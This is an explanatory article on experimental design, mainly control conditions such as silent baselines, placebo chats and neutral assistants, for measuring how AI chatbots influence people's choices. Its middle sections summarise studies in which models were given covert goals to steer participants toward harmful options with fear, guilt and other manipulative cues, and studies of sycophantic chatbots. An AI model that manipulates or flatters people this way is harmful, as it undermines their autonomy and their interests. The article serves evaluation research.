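# Silent-baseline conditions in persuasion experiments: measuring an AI agent's influence on human choices

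## What a silent baseline measures

A silent baseline is a condition in a persuasion experiment in which people make a decision, and give their reasons for it, with no input from any AI agent. Researchers compare their choices with those of similar people who faced the same decision after an agent had argued for one of the options. The difference between the two groups' choices estimates the agent's influence. Much of the evidence on how well chatbots persuade comes from similar comparisons, though the control group is not always a silent baseline. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public comparison, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK argued about politics with 19 language models. Their attitudes ended up about 10 points away from those of a control group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Interpreting that difference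 requires knowing what the control group did.

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot that recommends a particular savings account, and 70 of them choose it. If 30% of comparable people choose that account when nobody recommends it, the chatbot raised the share by 40 percentage points. If 70% choose it anyway, the chatbot had no net effect. If 80% do, it lowered the share by 10 points, perhaps because the sales pitch put people off. Without the second group, researchers could not tell which of these happened, even by reading the conversations closely.

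In the vocabulary of such experiments, the chatbot is the agent, meaning the AI system whose effect is in question, and the savings account is the target option, the one the agent is trying to get people to choose. A condition is a set of circumstances in which the experimenter places a group of participants; here there are two, one with the agent and one without. The baseline rate is the share of people who choose the target option in the silent baseline: 30, 70 or 80 per cent in the three versions. Influence is the difference between what people choose with the agent and what they would have chosen without it. For a whole group, the simplest estimate is a subtraction:

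influence = share choosing the target option with the agent − baseline rate

Other measures, such as odds ratios, are calculated from the same two shares. A person's choice in the silent baseline is an unprompted preference, which they may not have held before the question came up. Asking for reasons in both conditions keeps the task the same and lets the researcher see whether the agent also changed the reasons people give for their choice.

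### Two possible choices, one of them visible

The definition of influence depends on what a person "would have chosen" without the agent, which statisticians handle with a framework of potential outcomes. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces this framework to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Y(1) is the choice a person would make after meeting the agent, and Y(0) is the choice the same person would make without it. Each equals 1 if the person chooses the target option and 0 otherwise. The agent's influence on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is +1 if the agent moved the person to the target option, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it moved the person away from that option.

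We can never observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person at the same moment. Once someone has heard the agent's case and made the choice Y(1), we cannot observe Y(0), the choice they would have made if the agent had stayed silent. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score under the new programme, but not the score the same child would have got from a year of the standard programme.

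One way out is to stop asking about the individual. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so the average influence across a population is

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

and the two averages on the right can come from different people. Those who meet the agent supply the first. Those in the silent baseline supply the second. Holland called this the statistical solution, and he stressed that how people end up in one group or the other is very important.

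Ding uses a simulation to show how misleading a comparison of treated and untreated patients can be. The simulation has 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcomes by about 0.5 on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows how each patient would respond, treats only those the treatment will not hurt. Comparing this doctor's treated and untreated patients makes the treatment appear to raise outcomes by 2.17. A "clueless doctor", who flips a coin for each patient, gets an estimate of −0.55, close to the true effect. The perfect doctor's comparison fails partly because, in this simulation, the patients who stood to gain would also have done well without treatment.

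Persuasion studies run into the same trouble whenever people decide for themselves whether to talk to the agent. Imagine a bank's website where customers can open a chat window if they like. Of those who do, 70 per cent choose the promoted account; of those who don't, 40 per cent. The gap of 30 points has two parts:

observed gap = influence on those who chatted + (what the chatters would have chosen alone − what the others chose alone)

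If 65 per cent of the chatters wanted the account before they opened the chat, the agent's influence on them is 5 points, and the other 25 points reflect who chooses to chat.

Random assignment removes the second part. The experimenter uses a lottery to decide who meets the agent and who chooses in silence, so no trait of a person, measured or not, affects which group they join. On average the two groups then have the same Y(0), and the silent group's choices can stand in for those the agent's group would have made without the agent. In any single experiment, though, the groups can still differ by chance. With 100 people in each group and true shares around 75 per cent, chance alone produces a gap of ten points or more about one time in ten, so we would need a larger experiment before believing the −10 in the savings case.

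The notation also relies on two assumptions that an experimenter can break without noticing. The first is that "with the agent" means one specified thing, such as a particular model with a particular set of instructions. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the study then has an extra condition. The second is that one person's choice doesn't depend on which group anyone else was assigned to, which fails if participants discuss the study with each other.

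### What the average hides

The comparison uses averages, so it cannot show which people the agent influenced. The table shows two invented groups of 100 people. In both, 70 people would choose the target option with the agent and 70 would without it, so a silent baseline would give an influence of zero for each group.

| Choice without the agent | Choice with the agent | People in group A | People in group B |
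|---|---|---|---|
| Target option | Target option | 70 | 50 |
| Something else | Target option | 0 | 20 |
| Target option | Something else | 0 | 20 |
| Something else | Something else | 30 | 10 |

The agent changed nobody's mind in group A. In group B it changed 40 people's minds, 20 toward the option it promoted and 20 away from it. The experiment can't distinguish these two outcomes because it measures only how many people chose each option, and the changes in group B cancel out.

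A large average leaves some of the same uncertainty. In the version of the savings case with an influence of +40 points, the chatbot must have persuaded at least 40 people in 100, but it could have persuaded as many as 70 while dissuading all 30 who would have picked the account unaided. So we can't say that the chatbot persuaded any particular one of the 70 customers who took the advice, or give an exact probability that it did.

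### Agreement, influence and manipulation

A silent baseline measures only an agent's influence on people, not whether they agreed with it or whether it manipulated or harmed them. People often confuse these three findings.

Agreement is the easiest sign of influence to observe but the weakest evidence of it, partly because the agent may be agreeing with the person. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with no one. The chatbot affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people rated its advice as more convincing. Yet those who talked to it said they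 would give £25.80 on average, compared with £30.40 in the group without advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The chatbot's suggestions help to explain this. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave away the full £97 all 20 times. When it suggested a sum in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble the participants by accommodating their perspective. Someone who had only the transcripts would have seen that the participants and the model largely agreed, and might well have concluded that the model had brought about the agreement.

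The study did not detect any influence, but that does not show there was none. The reported figures imply a 95% range for the chatbot's average effect of roughly £10 less to £1 more, and the study's Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for no difference between the chatbot and silence. The chatbot also had no target option, so it could in principle have nudged generous people up and cautious people down, as in group B above.

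Influence can be good or bad for the person. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of the same virtual index fund. Because of the fees, one provider left the investor with more money whatever the market did, although this was hard to see. Relative to a group that got no advice, a chatbot promoting the better provider raised the share choosing it by 23.6 percentage points. When instructed to favour the worse provider, the same chatbot cut that share by 29.3 points. Measured toward the option the chatbot promoted, both effects are positive and broadly similar in size. We can tell that the first saved people money and the second cost them money only because the researchers set the fees so that there would be a right answer. Most decisions worth studying, such as how to vote or how much to give away,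 have no such standard for judging which choice is better.

Manipulation concerns how an agent influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion that works by getting around a person's capacity to reason or wearing it down. Simon instead distinguishes manipulation, which deceives people, from persuasion, which offers reasons they can inspect and reject. On either definition, an agent that uses accurate facts and one that invents deadlines could move the same number of people, and they would then score equally against a silent baseline.

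In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. They measured propensity by counting how often the model used manipulative cues in conversation, and efficacy by comparing changes in people's beliefs and behaviour with those in a control condition. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how far it succeeded. An agent may therefore use many manipulative tactics and influence hardly anyone. Akbulut and colleagues still count the attempt as a harm, because it fails to respect the person's autonomy.

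### Names for the condition

"Silent baseline" is not a standard term, and the literature uses several other names for such conditions. Maier and colleagues write "No Advice control", and Greubel and colleagues write "NA (No Advice)". *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has a "control condition" in which people go on to their final decision without any AI conversation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which tests whether people with access to AI advice become less willing to decline a question, has a "baseline condition".

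A condition called "baseline" is not always silent. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the "Baseline" condition is a conversation with a chatbot whose instructions imitate the style of ordinary consumer products. Akbulut and colleagues use "baseline" for people who turned over information cards selected to favour one option. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Each of these comparisons is useful, but none measures influence relative to silence. Holland made the general point that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", so interpreting a result requires checking the methods section for what the control participants did.

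### Why developers and regulators want the number

AI companies and governments have recently added harmful manipulation to the documents they use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that Google DeepMind would track it as a severe risk. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps an "exploratory" threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI, so the threshold depends on a difference between two conditions. That baseline is not quite silent, because a world without generative AI still contains search engines and human salespeople. The Safety and Security chapter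 of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks. Providers must always assess these risks, according to a summary of the rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter also calls for evaluations with internal validity, which developers can demonstrate in part by controlling for confounding variables. Neither document's definition of harmful manipulation prescribes a particular experiment, but a developer who reports only how often people went along with its model has not measured whether the model changed their beliefs or behaviour.

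## Choosing what to compare the agent with

In the savings account example, 70% of people choose the account after a chatbot recommends it, and 30% choose it in silence. Suppose the researcher adds three groups that hear no sales pitch. The first has a placebo conversation, chatting with an AI about holidays, and 33% choose the account. The second reads a balanced leaflet about the accounts on offer, which is a static-information control, and 40% choose it. The third discusses the decision with a neutral assistant, an AI with no instructions to promote anything, and 45% choose it.

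The chatbot's effect is then 40 points, 37, 30 or 25, depending on the control. All four figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Together, the groups let the researcher take the total apart:

70 − 30 = (33 − 30) + (45 − 33) + (70 − 45)

40 = 3 + 12 + 25

Talking to an AI at all adds 3 points, discussing and learning about the decision adds 12, and the push towards one account adds 25. The same total can be divided differently using the leaflet. Reading about the accounts adds 10 points, discussing them with an AI instead of reading adds 5 more, and the push still adds 25. The estimate for "information" is therefore 12 points by the first method and 10 by the second, because people may learn different things from a conversation than from a page. Reporting which two groups were compared is safer than calling the difference "the effect of information".

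Even the 25 points reflect more than pressure, because an agent with a target option also picks the facts that favour it. An agent that was always polite and never appealed to emotion could still produce all 25 points.

Splitting the total effect into parts also takes a lot of participants. With 1,200 people in two equal groups, the 40-point effect has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If the same people are divided into four groups, the 3-point effect of talking to an AI has a margin of about 7 points, too wide to distinguish it from zero.

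### The case against silence

The main complaint about a silent baseline is that it removes too much at once. People in the silent group hear no arguments, but they also get no new facts, spend less time on the decision and have nobody paying attention to what they think. Any of these differences could explain why they choose differently from people who interacted with the agent, so a comparison with silence alone can't show that the agent's arguments worked.

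For some questions, the total effect is the right thing to measure. A bank deciding whether to put the chatbot on its website, or a regulator asking what happened when it did, wants to know what the chatbot's presence changed. That includes the effects of the facts and the extra minutes of attention, since both came with the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, though, a customer with no chatbot might search the web or ring a friend, so the comparison with silence can overstate what removing the chatbot would change.

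A silent group can also reverse the conclusion of an experiment that compares two AI systems. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and a stock fund. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then either went straight to the final choice, talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both versions were sycophantic, meaning that they favoured what the user already seemed to think. The person's leaning was supported by 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised and 77% of those the more sycophantic version raised.

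The researchers measured the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Compared with the silent group, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If the experiment had included only the two chatbots, the researchers would have found people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart after the more sycophantic one, and could easily have concluded that sycophantic AI drives people apart. The comparison with the silent group shows instead that ordinary AI brought people closer together and extra sycophancy mostly cancelled the effect. In a prediction survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

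The objection about time applies here too, since the silent group missed three minutes of thinking as well as the chat with the AI. The researchers found no sign that longer chats narrowed the gap more, but this is only weak evidence against the objection, because participants partly decided how long to talk. Adding a silent group told to think for three minutes before choosing would directly test whether thinking time matters.

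### A conversation about something else

A placebo conversation is useful when a researcher suspects that merely chatting with an AI changes people's answers. Both groups chat with an AI in the same window for a similar time, but only one group discusses the decision. The difference between the groups' answers therefore measures the effect of discussing the decision with the agent, but it doesn't separate the effect of the agent's information from the effect of its pushing.

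*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether AI conversations shift people's views in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts. The researchers asked 4,088 people in the US for their views on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. The study covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half of the topics concerned chatbots themselves, such as whether a chatbot may give answers that some people find offensive. Talking to a chatbot for ten minutes about any subject might change someone's views on these topics, so the researchers assigned a quarter of the participants to talk to the AI about travel.

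Among people who discussed the proposals, average views tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of this pattern in the travel group, and concluded that discussing the proposals had caused it. But the travel group was only a third as large, so the same pattern would have been harder to detect.

The placebo matters more for another of their findings. After discussing the proposals, participants held more widely scattered views, with the standard deviation up by about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. This change was statistically significant, so a study with no control group could have reported that AI conversations polarise people. But the change did not differ significantly from that in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the discussions and how much from answering the same questions twice.

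Travel was a reasonable choice for a study of policy views, but it would be a poor one for the savings account, since imagining a holiday might put people in the mood to spend. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. They argue that a placebo should account for nonspecific effects, an idea borrowed from medicine that refers to the effects of an experiment's incidental features. When researchers don't know which incidental features matter, Porter and Velez advise them to average over many placebos rather than rely on one. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to produce 5,000 placebo texts and tried the approach in two experiments with 2,975 people.

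The same idea applies to conversations. Suppose that, beyond the effect of chatting itself, talking about travel raises the share choosing the savings account by 4 points, cooking lowers it by 3, films raise it by 1 and sport lowers it by 2. An experiment that uses only travel is off by 4 points, while one that assigns people to the four topics at random has an average error of zero. The effects of real topics won't cancel exactly, but researchers may be able to spot a topic with a large effect by comparing the choices made after each one. Averaging keeps the effects common to all the conversations, which the placebo is meant to hold constant.

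### An assistant with nothing to promote

Comparing the agent with a neutral assistant keeps even more constant, because the researcher can use the same model, chat window and subject and change only the instruction to promote the target option. The difference in choices measures the effect of that instruction. This is the natural comparison for a company that already offers an assistant and is deciding whether to let advertisers instruct it.

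*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of control with 233 people. Participants considered hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one designed to be best and three designed to be harmful. Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to one of three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the options again. One agent had a hidden aim of steering people to a particular harmful option. Another had the same aim plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. The third, neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help and serve the user's interests.

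In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden-aim agent and 59.6% with the agent that also had the strategies, compared with 28.3% with the neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. People were randomly assigned to the agents, so these differences are good evidence that the hidden aim influenced their choices.

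The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the neutral agent was also trying to influence people, toward the option that served them best. In 31.7% of purchase cases, people switched to the best option after talking to it, compared with about 5% for either manipulative agent. The 33-point gap in harmful switches is therefore the difference between an agent working against the user and one working for the user. People left alone might have switched to harmful options more often than the neutral agent's group, since they would have had no help, and the manipulative agent's influence would then be below 33 points. They might instead have switched less often, since they would have heard nothing new, and its influence would then be above 33 points.

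A silent group would also help explain why so many people moved to harmful options after talking to the neutral agent. Sabour and colleagues suspect biases in the underlying model, but some people who rate four options twice will change their favourite even without talking to an AI.

Other experiments confirm that an AI can influence people without instructions to do so. Nobody told the models in *DeliberationBench* to persuade, yet they shifted views relative to the travel chat. The ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* moved people's choices by about a tenth of a standard deviation away from their initial leaning, on whichever side they had started. Using a neutral assistant as the control subtracts this influence:

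agent − neutral assistant = (agent − silence) − (neutral assistant − silence)

Subtracting the neutral assistant's results from the agent's hides any influence the two share. For example, a model may have learned in training to recommend its maker's products. If the neutral assistant runs on the same model, both groups are exposed to this habit and its effect cancels out, however many people it sways. Experiments lasting weeks that use an unmodified assistant as the control have the same problem.

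### Cards that took sides

In a static-information condition, people read about the decision but have nobody to talk to. If the material is balanced, the difference between this group and the agent's group combines the effect of the agent's push towards the target option with any effect of conversation itself, such as being able to ask questions and get tailored replies. If the material is slanted towards the target option, both groups are pushed, and the difference shows how much more or less persuasive the agent is than the text.

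Akbulut and colleagues used slanted material in their nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The agent was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first placed themselves on a scale of 0 to 100 between two positions. These were for and against a policy in the policy studies, a steady fund and a risky one in the finance studies, and two fictitious food supplements in the health studies. The researchers then assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions.

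In the "explicit steering" condition, the model had a covert goal of moving the person in a particular direction and instructions to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, it had a covert goal but no instruction to use those cues, and it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Participants in both conditions exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Those in the control condition turned over six information cards instead.

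On the policy cards, all six arguments supported the same side. In finance, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other, in the style of analysts' opinions. In health, people read three favourable reviews of one supplement and three unfavourable reviews of its rival, supposedly from focus groups. The researchers chose at random which side the cards would favour.

Participants then placed themselves on the scale again. For people who had started in the middle or on the promoted side, Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the promoted end. For people who had started on the other side, they counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. They also recorded whether people would in principle take an action, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and whether they would commit part of their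 bonus payment, for instance by donating it or investing it in their chosen portfolio.

They reported the results as odds ratios. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 316 people but not those of 328 others, which gives odds of 0.96. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 99 people but not those of 489 others, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the unrounded odds gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model and the cards did equally well. Each cell below shows explicit steering first, then non-explicit steering.

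| Outcome, relative to the cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Action in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Action with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The belief results in policy and finance are all clearly above 1. The action results are smaller, and their 95% intervals include 1 for money in policy, in-principle actions in finance, and every action in health.

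These ratios measure the model's advantage over one-sided reading cards. They are cautious estimates of its influence compared with silence only if the cards moved people in the intended direction. If the cards instead annoyed readers into holding their opposing views more firmly, the ratios would overstate the model's influence.

The odds ratios also don't show which feature of the conversation gave the model its advantage. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, conversation may have let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. If so, part of the 4.76 odds ratio reflects better teaching. A comparison with a neutral assistant explaining the same two funds would have helped separate the effect of teaching from that of persuasion. In policy, the explicit instruction to manipulate seems to have added little. Manipulative cues appeared in 30% of the model's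 replies with the instruction and 9% without it, but the odds ratios were nearly the same.

### The health result

The underlying shares suggest a more ordinary explanation for the health figure of 0.73, although it looks as if talking to the model put people off the supplement it was promoting.

| Share whose belief strengthened | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
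| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The health cards were far more effective than the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have found focus-group reviews more appealing than analysts' opinions or summaries of search results. Under explicit steering, a larger share of people strengthened their belief in health than in finance, yet the odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance, mostly because of the difference between the cards.

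We can't tell from the data whether the model in the non-explicit condition backfired, because nobody measured what share of people would have strengthened their preference if they had answered twice with nothing in between. If that share was 20%, the model raised it by 30 points and the cards raised it by 38. If it was 50%, the model had no effect, and if it was 55%, the model did put people off.

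In finance, only 17% of people moved that far even after reading six slanted cards, which suggests that such large shifts are uncommon without a reason. Health decisions may differ, but the most likely of these readings is that the model persuaded some people to favour its supplement more strongly and the reviews persuaded more people to do so.

Google DeepMind's public description of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), labels the control a "Non-AI Baseline" and reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health topics. That is true relative to the cards. But in health, about 55% of the people who started on the other side switched under explicit steering, compared with about 49% in policy. Raw shares like these don't measure influence either, but given the higher share in health, its low ranking depends heavily on how good the reviews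 were. The model itself may also have done worse in health, where participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other domains.

The comparisons between countries have a related weakness. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. But the tests combine the conditions and compare how often people changed their views or took an action, without subtracting the rate in each country's control group. A country whose people sign more petitions whatever they have just read would appear more open to AI manipulation. To compare the AI's influence across countries, we would need the difference between the agent and the control in each country.

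### "Improves on non-generative AI baseline"

An earlier version of this experiment informed a decision about releasing a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states in its summary for harmful manipulation that the model's "manipulative efficacy improves on non-generative AI baseline". It reports no significant increase over earlier models and says the model did not reach the alert threshold, a warning level that the company sets below the capability it considers dangerous.

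The baseline was a group who read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position, not people left to themselves. Of the study's 610 UK participants, 189 read the flashcards and 421 talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The result means that the model changed more minds or prompted more action than the flashcards did. It doesn't show how many people the model influenced compared with saying nothing to them.

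This control is defensible because Google's framework compares a model with a world that lacks only generative AI, and slanted cards match that world more closely than silence does. But cards vary in quality, as the later health studies showed. If the company sets its alert threshold on the odds ratio against the cards, better-written cards would make the same model look safer.

The claim about earlier models is more reliable. Google DeepMind found no significant difference in efficacy between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when two models are measured against the same control, the control cancels out of the comparison between them. Researchers can therefore track whether models are becoming more persuasive without settling which control to use, but this comparison does not show how persuasive either model is.

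The same safety report also used "control" to mean a neutral assistant instructed to help the user reach a decision. To count how often the model used manipulative techniques, Google DeepMind compared it with this assistant in conversations with simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues later ran the same comparison, also with simulated users rather than real participants, and found manipulative cues in 1.9% of the neutral assistant's replies and in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering.

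### Matching the control to the question

A researcher who can run two control groups will often do best with a silent one and another that rules out the rival explanation critics are most likely to raise. Greubel and colleagues' fund-choice experiment, for instance, included a no-advice group, so its results do not depend on the quality of some other source of advice. A silent group in the DeepMind health studies would have shown whether the model backfired.

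| Question | Control | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent's presence change? | Silent baseline | The decision and the questions about it | Everything the agent brings, including facts, time, attention and the push |
| Does it matter what the agent says about the decision, or would any AI chat do? | Placebo conversation, on topics assigned at random | Contact with an AI, time and effort | Information about the decision, plus the push |
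| Does the agent do more than supply the facts? | Balanced static information | The main facts on offer | The push, plus what conversation adds to reading |
| Is the agent more persuasive than one-sided material that people already meet? | Slanted static information | The direction of the push | The agent's advantage over that particular material |
| What does an instruction to promote an option add? | Neutral assistant on the same model | The model, the subject and the chat format | The effect of the instruction, leaving out any influence the model has by default |
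| Is a new model more persuasive than an old one? | The old model with the same instructions | The task and the target option | The change between models, but not the total influence of either |

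## Asking for choices and reasons without influencing them

Even without the agent, the researcher's description of the decision can still influence people's choices. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, ran an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One question offered a choice of magazine subscriptions. Some people chose between online access for $59 and print plus online access for $125. Others were also offered print alone for $125, which is worse than getting both for the same price.

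In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), some participants chose a subscription alone, while others had to message a chatbot first. The paper's estimates imply that 78% of those choosing alone picked the cheap subscription from two options, and 68% picked it from three. With the chatbot, the shares were 85% and 55%. So the chatbot raised the share by 7 percentage points when there were two options and lowered it by 13 when there were three. If a researcher had accidentally shown the third option only to the chatbot group, they would have compared 55% with 78% and estimated the chatbot's influence at −23 points instead of −13.

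### One page for everyone

The simplest safeguard is to show both groups the same description of the decision, with the same options and facts, and to give their choices the same consequences. After reading it, people in the agent condition chat with the agent before choosing, while people in the silent condition either choose immediately or first wait about as long as a chat would take.

The order of the options affects people's choices even when the options are identical. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. If a researcher always puts the target option in the favoured position, its placement will raise the baseline rate and leave the agent fewer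 people to persuade. Shuffling the options separately for each participant prevents this.

The question also shouldn't reveal the target option. "Would you lock your money away to earn more interest?" points to one account, while "Which account do you choose?" does not. Layout can also reveal the target. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short tutorial on how language models work makes people harder to persuade. In one of its three tasks, an agent helped people choose among five New York hotels and marked some as "Featured". Those labels were part of the persuasion, so a silent version of the task would show the same hotels without the labels.

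The stakes also have to be the same for the silent group as for the group that talks to the agent. In another task, an agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, and participants knew that no real money would change hands. Nearly three-quarters agreed to give, and those who did pledged an average of more than $60 out of a possible $100. People are presumably more generous with imaginary money, so comparing them with a silent group that gave real money would make the agent look more persuasive than it was.

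Here is a script for the savings account decision, assuming that the chat in the agent condition lasts about three minutes.

> You have £500 to save for one year. We will pick one participant in 200 at random and really pay £500 into the account that person chooses.
>
> Account A pays 4% interest. You can take your money out at any time.
>
> Account B pays 5% interest. You cannot take your money out until the year ends.
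>
> Please think about which account would suit you. The answer buttons will appear in three minutes.
>
> Which account do you choose?
>
> *(On a new page, with no way back)* Why did you choose that account? Please write down everything that mattered to you. There are no right or wrong answers.

The survey software decides at random which account comes first. The agent group sees the same page and spends the three minutes chatting with the agent. The script doesn't mention persuasion, because people who guess a study's purpose may change their answers. People in the silent group may not spend the wait thinking. A researcher who wants to measure the agent's total effect should let them answer whenever they like.

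### What the reasons add

Suppose the agent argues for Account B because it pays more interest, and 70 of 100 people choose B in both the agent group and the silent group. If 60 of the 100 people in the silent group choose B and mention the interest, most people already had the agent's main argument in mind, and hearing it from the agent was unlikely to change many of their choices.

If 10 people in the silent group chose B for the interest, and 60 did so after talking to the agent, the agent changed the reasons people gave without changing the overall choice. This could matter later, because someone who chose the account for its interest rate may leave when another bank offers more, while someone who wanted to keep the money out of reach may stay.

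Both counts are out of everyone in the group, not just those who chose the target option, because the agent may have changed who those people are. If B's share rises from 30% to 70%, most of the 70 people in 100 who chose it would not have done so without the agent. Their reasons may differ from those of the original 30, even if none of the original 30 changed their reasons.

### Turning free text into numbers

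People should answer in their own words, because a checklist that includes "higher interest" would show the silent group the agent's argument. In free text, people leave out reasons that seem too obvious to mention, but they do this in both conditions.

Before collecting the answers, the researcher writes a coding scheme, a list of categories with a definition and an example for each. For the savings accounts, the categories might be interest, access to the money, self-control, habit and "other". Each argument in the agent's instructions needs a category, and a small pilot without the agent will show what other reasons people give. The scheme is written first because anyone who has seen the results can find a grouping that makes two conditions look different.

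Next, someone who won't be doing the coding removes any mention of the agent from the answers and shuffles the conditions together. Two coders who don't know which condition an answer came from then work through them separately. To check the coding, the researcher calculates a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often the coders would agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

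A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. After the coders settle their disagreements, the researcher compares how often each reason appears in each condition. With ten categories and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance will produce on average about one false difference every two experiments, so it helps to name in advance the one or two reasons of most interest.

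In Fan and colleagues' study, for example, 274 participants either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. They then met an agent that asked for a donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels. Two of the researchers sorted participants' reasons into practical (such as price or location), personal (such as a wish to help) and AI-related (such as the agent's recommendation or the information it gave). Their kappa was .83, which implies that they agreed on roughly 89% of the answers, since they would have agreed on about 36% by chance given how common each category was. Fan and colleagues don't report whether these two researchers knew who had taken the tutorial.

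Of the 146 people who did what the agent wanted and gave a reason, 26 (18%) gave an AI-related one. People who refused a request to give money for no cause mentioned the agent much more often (23 of 53), with complaints such as "the agent kept repeating". Fan and colleagues note that among people who agreed to donate, AI-related reasons were more common after the tutorial (25%) than after the video (10%). But that is nine people against four, which could easily be chance, and the percentages cover only people who agreed, so the problem of changing membership described above applies here too.

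The agent may have influenced more than 18% of those who went along with it, since someone who booked a hotel because the agent had praised its location might give the location as the reason. One person who rejected the promoted hotel wrote "Great location and fits the budget", and people who accepted it gave much the same reasons. Everyone in the experiment talked to an agent, so we can't tell how many would have chosen the promoted hotel, or praised its location, without one.

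Adding a silent group would also require different categories of reasons. Nobody in that group could give an AI-related reason, so a difference between groups in that category would mean nothing. The coders would need to record the content of each reason, such as location or price, and note separately whether the person mentioned the agent.

### When explaining a choice changes it

Asking people for their reasons can affect their decision. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to judge brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who only judged the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. A questionnaire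 that asks people to rate the interest, safety and convenience of each account before they choose can therefore affect their choice.

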